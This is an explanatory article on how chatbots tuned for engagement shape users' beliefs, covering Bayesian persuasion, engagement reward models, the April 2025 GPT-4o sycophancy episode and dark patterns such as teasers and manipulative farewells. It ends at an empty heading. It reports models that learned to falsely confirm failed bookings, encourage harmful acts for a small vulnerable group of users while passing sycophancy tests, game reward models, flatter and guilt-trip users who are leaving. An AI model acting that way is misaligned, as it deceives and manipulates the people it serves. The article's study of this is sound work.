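# How chatbots optimised for engagement shape users' beliefs over long conversations

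## What it means for a chatbot to shape beliefs

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce the next words of a reply. Companies then adjust these models, partly using records of how people react to them. A chatbot is engagement-optimised if its training, tuning or product tests reward continued use, directly or through a stand-in such as user ratings. People ask chatbots about their health, politics and marriages, so the tuning can affect what they hear about the world and when. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study how this affects beliefs over extended use, which can mean one very long conversation or many over weeks.

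### Two answers to one question

Suppose a woman who is unsure about this year's flu shot asks two chatbots whether it is safe. The first sends a single message covering the common side effects, the rare severe allergic reaction, what the large studies found and who should see a doctor first. She reads it in two minutes. The second starts with sore arms and offers to explain the one ingredient people worry about. She accepts, and it follows each explanation with another offer. After twenty replies and forty minutes, she has read everything that was in the first chatbot's message.

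In March 2026, ChatGPT ended some answers with a teaser. MediaCat UK reported that Reddit users shared examples, including a reply about a shaggy haircut that closed with "There's one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts". Even "How can I rake my yard?" drew such endings until about 16 March, according to the forum post *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*.

People do not always notice or mind when a chatbot's reply is manipulative. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 regular chatbot users in their late teens or twenties two replies to a programmer who asked what was wrong with a loop. One reply named the bug in a couple of sentences, and the other explained it at needless length. Only 19 of the 34 saw anything manipulative in the longer reply, while 31 objected when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice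 about sleep.

Each of the flu-shot conversations is one session, meaning one continuous conversation. Engagement is how much somebody uses a system, and different measures of it can give different results. The second chatbot has much higher engagement by session length or number of messages, but the first might have higher engagement by return visits, since a person who got a good answer in two minutes has a reason to come back. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for, and that it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It added that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) present an economic model of a platform that tries to hold its user, and measure engagement as the total attention the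 user gives to the information the platform sends.

What a user believes is separate from how long she stays in the conversation. Her prior is the probability she gives to a claim such as "the flu shot is dangerous" before reading a message, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. A message can properly change that probability only if it is a signal, meaning that its content depends on what is true. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) defines a signal as a set of possible messages plus the probability of each message in each state of the world. A teaser is not a signal, because it would read the same whether or not the shot were safe. A conversation of twenty replies may therefore contain only a few signals.

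### One update, with numbers

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change that a signal should produce. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a chatbot that passes on facts resembling news headlines about vaccines, and their numbers make a convenient example. Say that a headline is reassuring ("study finds no link to autism") with probability 3/5 if the shot is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous. The remaining headlines are alarming ("child has severe allergic reaction"), so those have probability 2/5 if the shot is safe and 3/5 if it is dangerous. The user starts undecided, at 50%, and reads one alarming headline:

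P(dangerous | alarming) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The bottom of the fraction is the total chance of seeing an alarming headline, and the top is the part of that chance that comes from the shot being dangerous. Her posterior is 60%.

Odds make longer conversations easier to follow. Each alarming headline multiplies the odds of danger by 3/2, and each reassuring one multiplies them by 2/3. A second alarming headline takes her to odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. Chandra and colleagues treat 99% as the level at which a user might act on a false belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment. To reach 99% from 50%, she needs to see twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones.

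Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so spreading facts over many turns makes no difference to a user who updates this way and reads to the end. It can make a large difference if she stops early. If a chatbot has twenty headlines to show her, eight alarming and twelve reassuring, reading them all leaves her at 16%. But if the first six are alarming and she stops there, she is left at 92%.

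The calculation is also correct only if every headline is new evidence. Five replies about the same allergic reaction should count as one piece of evidence, but a tired reader might well count them as five.

### Misleading with true facts

A chatbot can change a user's belief a lot using only true headlines. Suppose that the shot is safe, and that for each of its twenty replies the chatbot finds two true headlines and mentions one. In a typical run, both headlines are alarming in three of the twenty pairs, both are reassuring in seven, and the other ten pairs have one of each, for a total of 16 alarming headlines and 24 reassuring ones. A user who saw all forty would put the chance that the shot is dangerous at 4%.

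An impartial chatbot picks one headline from each pair at random, so she hears about eight alarming headlines and twelve reassuring ones and ends up 16% sure that the shot is dangerous. If the chatbot instead mentions the alarming headline whenever a pair contains one, she hears thirteen alarming headlines and seven reassuring ones. If she assumes the choice is random, she ends up 92% sure that a safe shot is dangerous, even though every headline she heard was true.

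Her mistake is about how the chatbot chooses headlines. It sends an alarming headline unless both headlines in the pair are reassuring, so the probability of receiving an alarming one is 0.84 if the shot is dangerous and 0.64 if it is safe. An alarming headline should therefore multiply her odds that the shot is dangerous by about 1.3 instead of 1.5. A reassuring headline is much stronger evidence than she assumes, because it means both headlines were reassuring, and it should multiply the odds by 4/9. With these factors, the same thirteen alarming and seven reassuring headlines give an 11% probability that the shot is dangerous.

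| What the user reads | What she assumes about the choice | Her final probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 headlines | No choice to allow for | 4% |
| 20, picked at random | Random | 16% |
| 20, alarming ones preferred | Random | 92% |
| The same 20 | Alarming ones preferred | 11% |

Like the chatbot above, the "factual" chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulate can only make true statements. It chooses whichever fact best supports what the user has just said, whereas the one above always favours the same side.

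Nobody outside a thought experiment knows the selection rule this exactly. A user may suspect that a chatbot favours whatever keeps her reading, but she has to guess how strongly and on which topics. Most real users probably fall between the last two rows.

### What a sender cannot do to a rational user

The user in the last row has a protection that follows from the laws of probability. Before each message arrives, take the average of the posteriors she might end up with, weighting each by how likely she thinks the message is. That average equals her prior:

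Σ P(message) × P(dangerous | message) = Σ P(dangerous and message) = P(dangerous)

In plainer terms, if she could foresee that the conversation would leave her more worried, she ought to be more worried already.

For example, a user who starts at 50% and knows the slanted chatbot's rule expects an alarming headline with probability 0.74, which would move her to 57%, and a reassuring one with probability 0.26, which would move her to 31%. The frequent small rises and occasional large falls cancel, so her average belief stays at 50%. A user who wrongly assumes the chatbot chooses at random moves to 60% or 40% instead. Because the alarming headline still comes 74% of the time, her average belief rises to 55%, and anyone who knew the chatbot's rule could have predicted that it would rise.

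Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who chooses the right signal can give a rational receiver any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant, must report the result honestly, and faces a judge who knows that he wants a conviction. The judge starts at a 30% probability of guilt and convicts at 50% or more. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so 3 times in 7 when the defendant is innocent. A result pointing to guilt raises the judge's probability to exactly 50%, and the other result lowers it to 0. The first happens 60% of the time, so her average belief is still 30%. But the investigation raises the share of defendants she convicts from none to 60%, even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

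The rule doesn't protect each person either, since half of the people the judge convicts are innocent. It averages over every way the world might be. Once the truth is fixed, beliefs do drift, and those of a user with a correct picture of the sender drift, on average, towards the truth. If the shot is safe, one reply from the slanted chatbot moves the informed user's belief that it is unsafe from 50% to an average of 47%, while the user who assumes a random choice moves to an average of 53%. So if an experiment finds that people move away from the truth on average, those people have probably misjudged the sender or given what they read the wrong weight.

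Models of engagement and models of agreement differ on whether a user's expected next belief always equals their present one. In Hébert and Zhong's model it does, which makes the user's beliefs a martingale. Chandra and colleagues start with a user who mistakenly assumes the chatbot is impartial, and the equality no longer holds.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Critics of engagement-optimised chatbots tend to claim all at once that users' beliefs become extreme, that those beliefs become false, that users are worse off, and that the tuning is to blame. Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false. Accounts of delusional spirals, in which a user grows highly confident of a false belief as the chatbot affirms it, make the claims especially easy to conflate.

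An extreme belief is a probability close to 0 or 1, or an attitude near the end of a scale. If the chatbot in the earlier example of forty headlines favours the reassuring ones, the trusting user hears seventeen of them and three alarming ones, and ends up 99.7% sure that the shot is safe. Her belief is extreme but true. She is surer than the full evidence warrants, since all forty headlines would have made her 96% sure, but she gets the shot and comes to no harm. Some extreme beliefs are worth having, such as near-certainty about a drug allergy. An attitude can also become more extreme without any factual error, as when someone moves from mild to strong support for lower taxes.

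A belief can also move in the wrong direction and stay moderate. One true but alarming headline about a safe shot raises the undecided user's belief that the shot is dangerous from 50% to 60%. If she would cancel her appointment only at 99%, this change in belief affects nothing else in her life.

The woman who spent 40 minutes on twenty replies finished with the same accurate belief that the other chatbot would have given her in two minutes, so she lost 38 minutes. That is a real loss compared with the user-optimal benchmark, which is the information and stopping time she would have chosen for herself. But she may still be better off than if she had never asked. Evidence about beliefs alone cannot show whether she is worse off, because it leaves out her time and what she did with the answer.

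Blaming engagement tuning is a causal claim, so it needs a comparison between chatbots that differ in their tuning and as little else as possible. A slant towards alarming facts could come from the text a model was trained on. Long conversations and strong beliefs could go together because people with strong beliefs talk longer. Even a reply that seems designed to keep the user talking is weak evidence of engagement tuning. Shi and colleagues point out that manipulative patterns can be deliberate or an accident of training, and the forum post about raking a yard attributes the teasers to a change in ChatGPT's standing instructions rather than to training.

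### How a chatbot differs from a news feed

Much of this reasoning also applies to older products. Hébert and Zhong had in mind platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, where an algorithm ranks posts and videos to hold a user's attention. Such a feed can select true facts as misleadingly as a chatbot can, but it can only rank what somebody has already made. If no article connects a user's headaches to the flu shot she had in October, the feed can't show her one, but a chatbot can write three fluent paragraphs on the subject in seconds.

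A chatbot can also respond to what a user says she thinks. Users often tell a chatbot their views directly, whereas a feed has to infer them from clicks. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, each round begins with the user stating an opinion, and the chatbot's reply can depend on it. If she raises a doubt, the next message can address that doubt specifically. This also makes chatbots good at correcting mistakes, because they can address one person's particular misunderstanding, while newspapers don't publish articles for a single reader.

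A chatbot may also carry details from one session to the next. Shi and colleagues argue that many turns and stored memory let small nudges build up. These nudges are in tone and framing, which are harder to identify than a hidden button on a website.

A social media feed usually includes other people, some of whom disagree with the user, but a chatbot conversation often includes nobody else. In *Technological folie à deux*, a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe the possible result as a "single-person echo chamber", in which a user's own interpretations are amplified and returned to her as if someone else had confirmed them. They say that much of their account is speculative and that nobody knows how common the pattern is. If she thinks to do it, a user can break the pattern by starting a fresh conversation or asking for the best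 case against her view, which is easier than rebuilding a feed.

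## How a chatbot comes to be tuned for engagement

The first stage of training a language model rewards it only for predicting text, so it doesn't favour long conversations over short ones. Companies can introduce that preference later, even if nobody wants users to stay too long. They can do so when software picks between drafts of a reply, when they train the model further on people's ratings, when they compare finished versions in a test, or when they write the instructions the model receives before every conversation.

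### Predicting whether the user will reply

The most direct method is to train a second model to guess whether the user will answer. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, published its version early. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. In the simplest version they labelled a reply 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if the conversation stopped there. A small language model then learned to predict the label from the reply and the text before it:

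R(reply) = P(user continues | reply, conversation so far)

Engineers call this a reward model, because its score stands in for the goal. Chai left the chatbot itself unchanged. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. Suppose that one draft in ten ends with a teaser and that drafts with teasers always score highest. The chance that at least one of four drafts contains a teaser is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so teasers become more than three times as common. With sixteen drafts, 81% of replies would have one. Irvine and colleagues found that conversations were about 14% longer with sixteen drafts than with four, but they stayed with four because extra drafts use computing time and slow the reply. An extra second of delay shortened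 conversations by 3%.

The label is the same whether a user left bored or satisfied. The two-minute answer about the flu shot would get a 0 because the woman read it and left, while nineteen of the other chatbot's twenty replies would get a 1. The label also doesn't depend on whether a reply is true. If alarming facts kept earlier users typing, the reward model will score alarming facts highly.

Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to random groups of users. A reward model trained on 12 million examples made the average conversation 51% longer. A separate thirty-day test compared three reward models with a baseline that had none. One predicted whether the user would continue, one predicted whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and one predicted both.

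| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Chai's chatbot was a small model tuned on novels, and much weaker than current ones. Meta has since described the same approach on a larger scale in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers fifteen versions of the model behind the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal was to raise engagement, which it measured as breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much they use them, counting only people who use them at all).

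Meta's main reward model learned from trained annotators, who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Other models predicted whether a real user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found these two predictions too easy to exploit as a direct training target, so they used them only to help pick the replies that the next version would learn from. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so the model predicting thumbs-ups learned to score flattery highly. Users also tended to skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so the model learned to score wordy answers above clarifying questions.

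In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12. One of the reward models rated its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, which is unusually high, but depth fell by 2.9%. Its replies also contained more emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning that a model may have learned to score well without becoming more engaging.

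The company caught this mistake because engagement fell. A version that misled people and raised engagement would have passed the same A/B test, and neither Chai nor Meta reports measuring what users came to believe.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. If the scores are users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, training rewards whatever users approve of at the moment they rate it, including answers they don't realise are wrong.

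*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test how far this can go. The researchers had a small open model from Meta, which already had safety training, converse with users played by other language models, which also rated its replies. After each round, they trained the model towards the replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ratings, then repeated the process.

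They built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

- A user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through.
- A user in a therapy-like conversation wanted to return to something destructive, such as drug use or theft. The model learned to encourage it.
- A user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
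- A user asked a political question that gave away an opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

All this appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

One objection is that the simulated users were built to reward bad behaviour. Real people in something like therapy often value hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from what the conversation revealed about them, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (agreeing with or validating users regardless of the truth) showed no difference between this model and the original.

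Attempts to prevent the damage had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false booking confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

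The experiment shows that a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to find a small vulnerable group if one exists, but not how many real users rate replies this way. Its conversations were only one or two exchanges long, because training on up to ten exchanges was unstable. It therefore couldn't test what happens when a company rewards approval over a whole evening's conversation.

### Choosing between versions by return visits

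A company can also use an A/B test to choose which model everybody gets. It gives each of several finished versions to a random group of users and compares a measure such as the share who come back the next day. The winning version may have scored best because it writes better code or because it flatters people, and the company releases all its traits together. This is a crude way to shape a model, because picking the best of eight versions yields three bits of information, far less than training can draw from thousands of rated replies, but it can determine which model hundreds of millions of people use.

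Ratings and A/B tests both contributed to the best-known failure so far, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

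The new version of GPT-4o did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an older version. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

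*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said the A/B test had shown that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going. The company replaced HH with GG, but GG was among the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, so the rollback fixed only part of the problem. When OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or roughly 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still chose it every day, and some of them protested.

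OpenAI's account is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, because the company could inspect its own training. But it isn't a controlled comparison, and OpenAI gives no figures separating the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes. The company says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

### Rewriting the instructions

A system prompt is text that a company places ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The company can change it without retraining the model, which is why OpenAI could act on a Sunday night.

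A company can also tune a chatbot's prompt for engagement. *SAGE* (2026) describes this process for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each cycle, the current prompt is tested against one to three alternatives that clinicians have reviewed. Alternatives that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy are dropped. The rest are judged mainly by the share of users who return the next day. A prompt that tells the chatbot to leave a topic open for tomorrow could therefore win, even if its author only meant the chatbot to sound caring.

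The argument for using return visits is partly that an app records them automatically, whereas many users won't fill in repeated questionnaires about their symptoms. People who use Ash more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire, but they may keep using it because they feel better. The link could also weaken once a company starts selecting prompts that increase return visits, since some prompts will bring people back without helping them. The sycophancy test is a safeguard against this, and ChatGPT's release process had no such test in April 2025.

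### Long sessions against return visits

So far these companies have rewarded different things and called them all engagement. The logs of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that ran from 2016 to 2019, suggest that the difference matters. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) examined the complete records of 2,000 users, treating thirty minutes of inactivity as the end of a session. The 10% of users with the most exchanges per session had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average.

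Brinkman and Grudin warn that these are only correlations. One possible reason for the pattern is that Zo remembered almost nothing, so a user who confided in it one evening had to start over the next day. Chatbots with memory may not have that problem. The pattern could also be partly a result of averaging. A person with a single session can easily average eighty exchanges, but an average over thirty sessions will rarely be that high, so the top tenth by average length would include many people with few sessions even if length had no effect on whether they returned.

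When the same users are sorted by motive, however, those who were attached to Zo had more and longer sessions. Those who treated it as a friend averaged 12 sessions of 23 exchanges, and those who treated it as a girlfriend averaged 10 sessions of 40. People who came for its games and other built-in skills averaged 3 sessions of 7 or 8 exchanges.

Chai's thirty-day test is better evidence because it assigned users at random. All three reward models led to longer conversations and more returning users, but a company choosing between them still faces a trade-off. Compared with rewarding continuation alone, rewarding continuation and acceptance together produced a smaller gain in length (16.8% instead of 23.6%) but more than twice the gain in returning users.

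The measure of engagement a chatbot is tuned for affects what a user is likely to read. Tuning for longer conversations rewards delaying the answer, while tuning for return visits favours answers that satisfy the user that day, which could be accurate or flattering.

### What the companies earn

When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) expected the company to find that promise hard to keep. OpenAI's spokesperson describes its aim as "healthy engagement". The promise doesn't cover return visits, so a company could keep it and still meet a target for daily users. OpenAI had set such a target in October 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition that month, and the linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the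 end of the year.

How a company makes money from a chatbot affects which measures it tries to raise. A subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, and every message uses computing power, so the company gains more from renewals than from long sessions. Advertising gives it a reason to want more messages. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to put ads in the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not in its more expensive subscriptions. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI was testing ads that appear during the processing time between prompts. The more prompts a person sends, the more chances OpenAI has to show these ads.

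Advertising still brings in little per user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026) reports advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than 1 billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar per user per year, while a year of the Go plan costs $96. For now, OpenAI earns far more by persuading someone to subscribe than by showing them a few extra ads.

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the American academics Brady and Finkel argue that advertising will push chatbots towards engagement. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. They reply that Facebook gave similar assurances, and that dependence on advertising shifts many small design decisions towards increasing time on the platform, without anyone choosing that outcome. Their forecast is based on analogy, and they offer no case of a chatbot that changed after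 ads arrived. They add that Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant to target ads on its other platforms, so a talkative user is valuable even if the chat carries no ads. Google, they write, has told advertisers that it plans to bring ads to its chatbot, Gemini, in 2026.

### What outsiders can infer

The public record is best for companion and character chatbots. Chai and Meta have published what they rewarded and how much engagement rose, and the account of Ash gives the measure its makers optimise. But Nie and colleagues describe the methods of Character.AI and Replika, two of the most popular companion services, as opaque. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained ChatGPT on user ratings and that its A/B tests look at usage patterns, but the evidence for how much daily return visits mattered in the April 2025 decision comes from what employees told reporters.

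Much of the rest is inferred from how chatbots behave. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an Atlantic journalist's test, in which ChatGPT kept offering headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last, while Gemini and Anthropic's Claude tended to answer more plainly. Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, took such follow-up questions as a sign that AI companies were trying to "juice engagement". OpenAI says it is trying to be helpful. Any of the methods above could produce such questions.

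## How replies are chosen and ordered to prolong a conversation

A chatbot can give the same information in one reply or spread it over ten. A dark pattern is a design feature that deceives or manipulates people in ways that may undermine their autonomy or well-being, such as making a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), written for the American digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on hundreds of published lists of dark patterns and identifies 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots.

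Many of the names on Joshi and colleagues' list of patterns come from older products. Replies that keep promising more count as "infinite scrolling", and requests for extra details count as "privacy Zuckering", named after the founder of Facebook. Appeals to the feelings of a user who is leaving count as "agents playing on emotion". The list describes things a chatbot could do, without measuring how often chatbots do them. Its examples come from news reports and single test conversations, and for a few patterns they had no example.

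### Withholding, teasing and offering more

Suppose a man asks a chatbot why the lower leaves of his tomato plants are turning yellow. The likely causes are too much water, too little nitrogen and a fungus called early blight. The chatbot can prolong the conversation by explaining only overwatering and mentioning that there are two other causes to rule out, so he has to ask about them one at a time. If his plants have blight and he leaves after the first reply, he will water them less while the fungus spreads.

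A chatbot can end a complete answer with a teaser. For example, it might explain all three causes of a gardener's problem, then add that most gardeners miss one early warning sign. The gardener can't tell whether the sign is worth another minute, because the chatbot hasn't said what it is. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT reply that ended with "If you want, I'll tell you what it is".

A closing offer is milder, because if the chatbot ends by asking whether he would like a watering schedule for his area, he at least knows what he is turning down. Joshi and colleagues write that ChatGPT and Claude frequently end replies with follow-up questions or suggested next steps, which they accept can be useful. Shi and colleagues use the term "interaction padding" for excessive follow-up questions or words, and compare it to websites that add steps to a task. Closing questions can also be advertisements.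 Shi and colleagues cite press reports that conversational search services were piloting "sponsored follow-up questions".

The order of the parts can also affect whether the man keeps reading. Opening with blight, the most alarming cause, gives him a reason to continue, but if the chatbot opens with overwatering, he may leave satisfied. Although the chatbot could eventually tell him the same things in either order, a reader who stops partway learns only what came first, as with the flu-shot headlines earlier.

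### Asking for context first

A chatbot can also postpone the whole answer. Before naming any cause, it might ask the man how old his plants are, whether they grow in pots, how often he waters them and whether he can send a photo. Some of these questions help, since roots drown easily in a pot without drainage, but others may not change the advice.

When Joshi and colleagues asked about furniture for a feng shui home, both ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room dimensions, the existing furniture and the budget, much as a designer would. In another test, ChatGPT explained some laboratory results and invited the user to share the full report, though it suggested leaving out the name and ID number. A user who shares the report gives up some privacy. Joshi and colleagues object mainly to persistent requests, which can lead people to share far more than they intended.

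Jarboui and Memari (2025), in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy*, report a test on real shoppers of how asking more questions affects the length of a conversation. The assistant was made by Gorgias, whose AI agent receives about 200,000 messages a day from customers of online shops. At each turn, it either recommends a product or asks for more detail. In the first version, a language model assessed whether the request was precise enough without access to the whole catalogue. The catalogue matters because "nails" is a vague request in a shop with hundreds of nail products but a precise one in a beauty shop that stocks a few.

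The new version searches the catalogue, takes the 50 best matches and calculates how evenly their relevance scores are spread:

B = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ / log k

Pᵢ is product i's share of the total score, and k is the number of products compared. B is 0 if one product has the whole score and 1 if all of them score equally. If one of four products has 97% of the score and the others have 1% each, B is about 0.12. The assistant recommends something when B is below a threshold and asks one or two questions when B is above it.

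There is a good argument for asking users to clarify a vague request, because an assistant that recommends something without asking will usually guess wrong. Jarboui and Memari checked past searches against the product page that each shopper visited next. That product was among the top ten results about 60% of the time when B was below 0.3, but only 20% of the time when B was above 0.8.

In an A/B test, sessions with the new version had more rounds of conversation than sessions with the old one. Purchases rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. Jarboui and Memari don't report how many shoppers took part or how large either change was, so the new version may still have increased purchases modestly.

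Gorgias set out to increase engagement and counts the longer conversations as a success. But asking a question before recommending anything almost always adds a round, even if the question is useless, so length can't show whether the questions were worth answering. Purchases are a better measure for the shop but an imperfect one for the shopper, who may be best served by learning that nothing in the catalogue suits her. Gorgias could have learned more by also counting returned goods or asking shoppers whether they found what they came for.

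### When the user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which signals to the software that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

If the man with the tomato plants writes that he is going to bed, a chatbot could appeal to guilt by replying that the evening will be lonely without him, or to curiosity by saying there is one more thing he should know about his plants.

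De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an artificial character. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye. The team collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two researchers coded every reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

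The audit can't show where the behaviour came from. Chai, which has published its method of rewarding replies that keep users typing, had the lowest rate of the five. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon (34% of the manipulative replies), followed by implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%). Hints that something was still to come made up only 16%.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these tactics by having 1,161 American adults talk for fifteen minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4. Each participant then had to say goodbye, and received one of six replies chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

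| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| A hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

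All five manipulative replies increased all three measures. The hint worked best, drawing about sixteen times as many messages as the polite goodbye. (The paper's headline figure of 14 times describes the increase.) The absolute effect was small, with the hint adding 82 seconds, or about 9%, to a fifteen-minute conversation. Participants had also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so many may have had no other reason to leave. People who need to be somewhere might ignore the hint.

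The two tactics the apps used most were the two weakest in the experiment. If the companies had tuned their farewells to keep users chatting longer, the hint should have been more common, though they may have been tuning for something else, such as return visits.

Participants also rated how curious, guilty and angry they had felt when they read the reply, and whether they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how much of the extra engagement each factor explained. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint on time, messages and words. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which is consistent with participants protesting in short bursts. One participant answered the plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment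 explained any of the effects.

Because participants gave these ratings after they had finished talking, those who stayed might have inferred from staying that they had been curious. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence. It compared only the hint and the polite goodbye, after conversations of five or fifteen minutes. The hint raised average curiosity on a 100-point scale from 50 to 68 in the shorter conversations and from 52 to 68 in the longer ones, while enjoyment barely changed. It also kept people talking equally well after both lengths, so it doesn't seem to require much of a relationship. Appeals to guilt might require one, and a user who has talked to the same companion for two years could respond to them quite differently.

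Participants who kept chatting after a manipulative reply were often still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of these continued conversations. In 75% of them the participant said again that they were going, and in 43% they softened this with some courtesy, as people do with each other. An app that counts messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

Some tactics may drive users away. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewell exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral goodbye, 70 for the plea and 74 for the pretended grab. The hint averaged 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye, even though readers rated it as more manipulative. Participants were only predicting their own behaviour after reading a few lines about a fictional app. But if real users behave similarly, a company that drops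 whatever drives people away would remove the plea and the pretended grab and keep the hint, which holds people in the conversation longest.

### How common hooks are in current models

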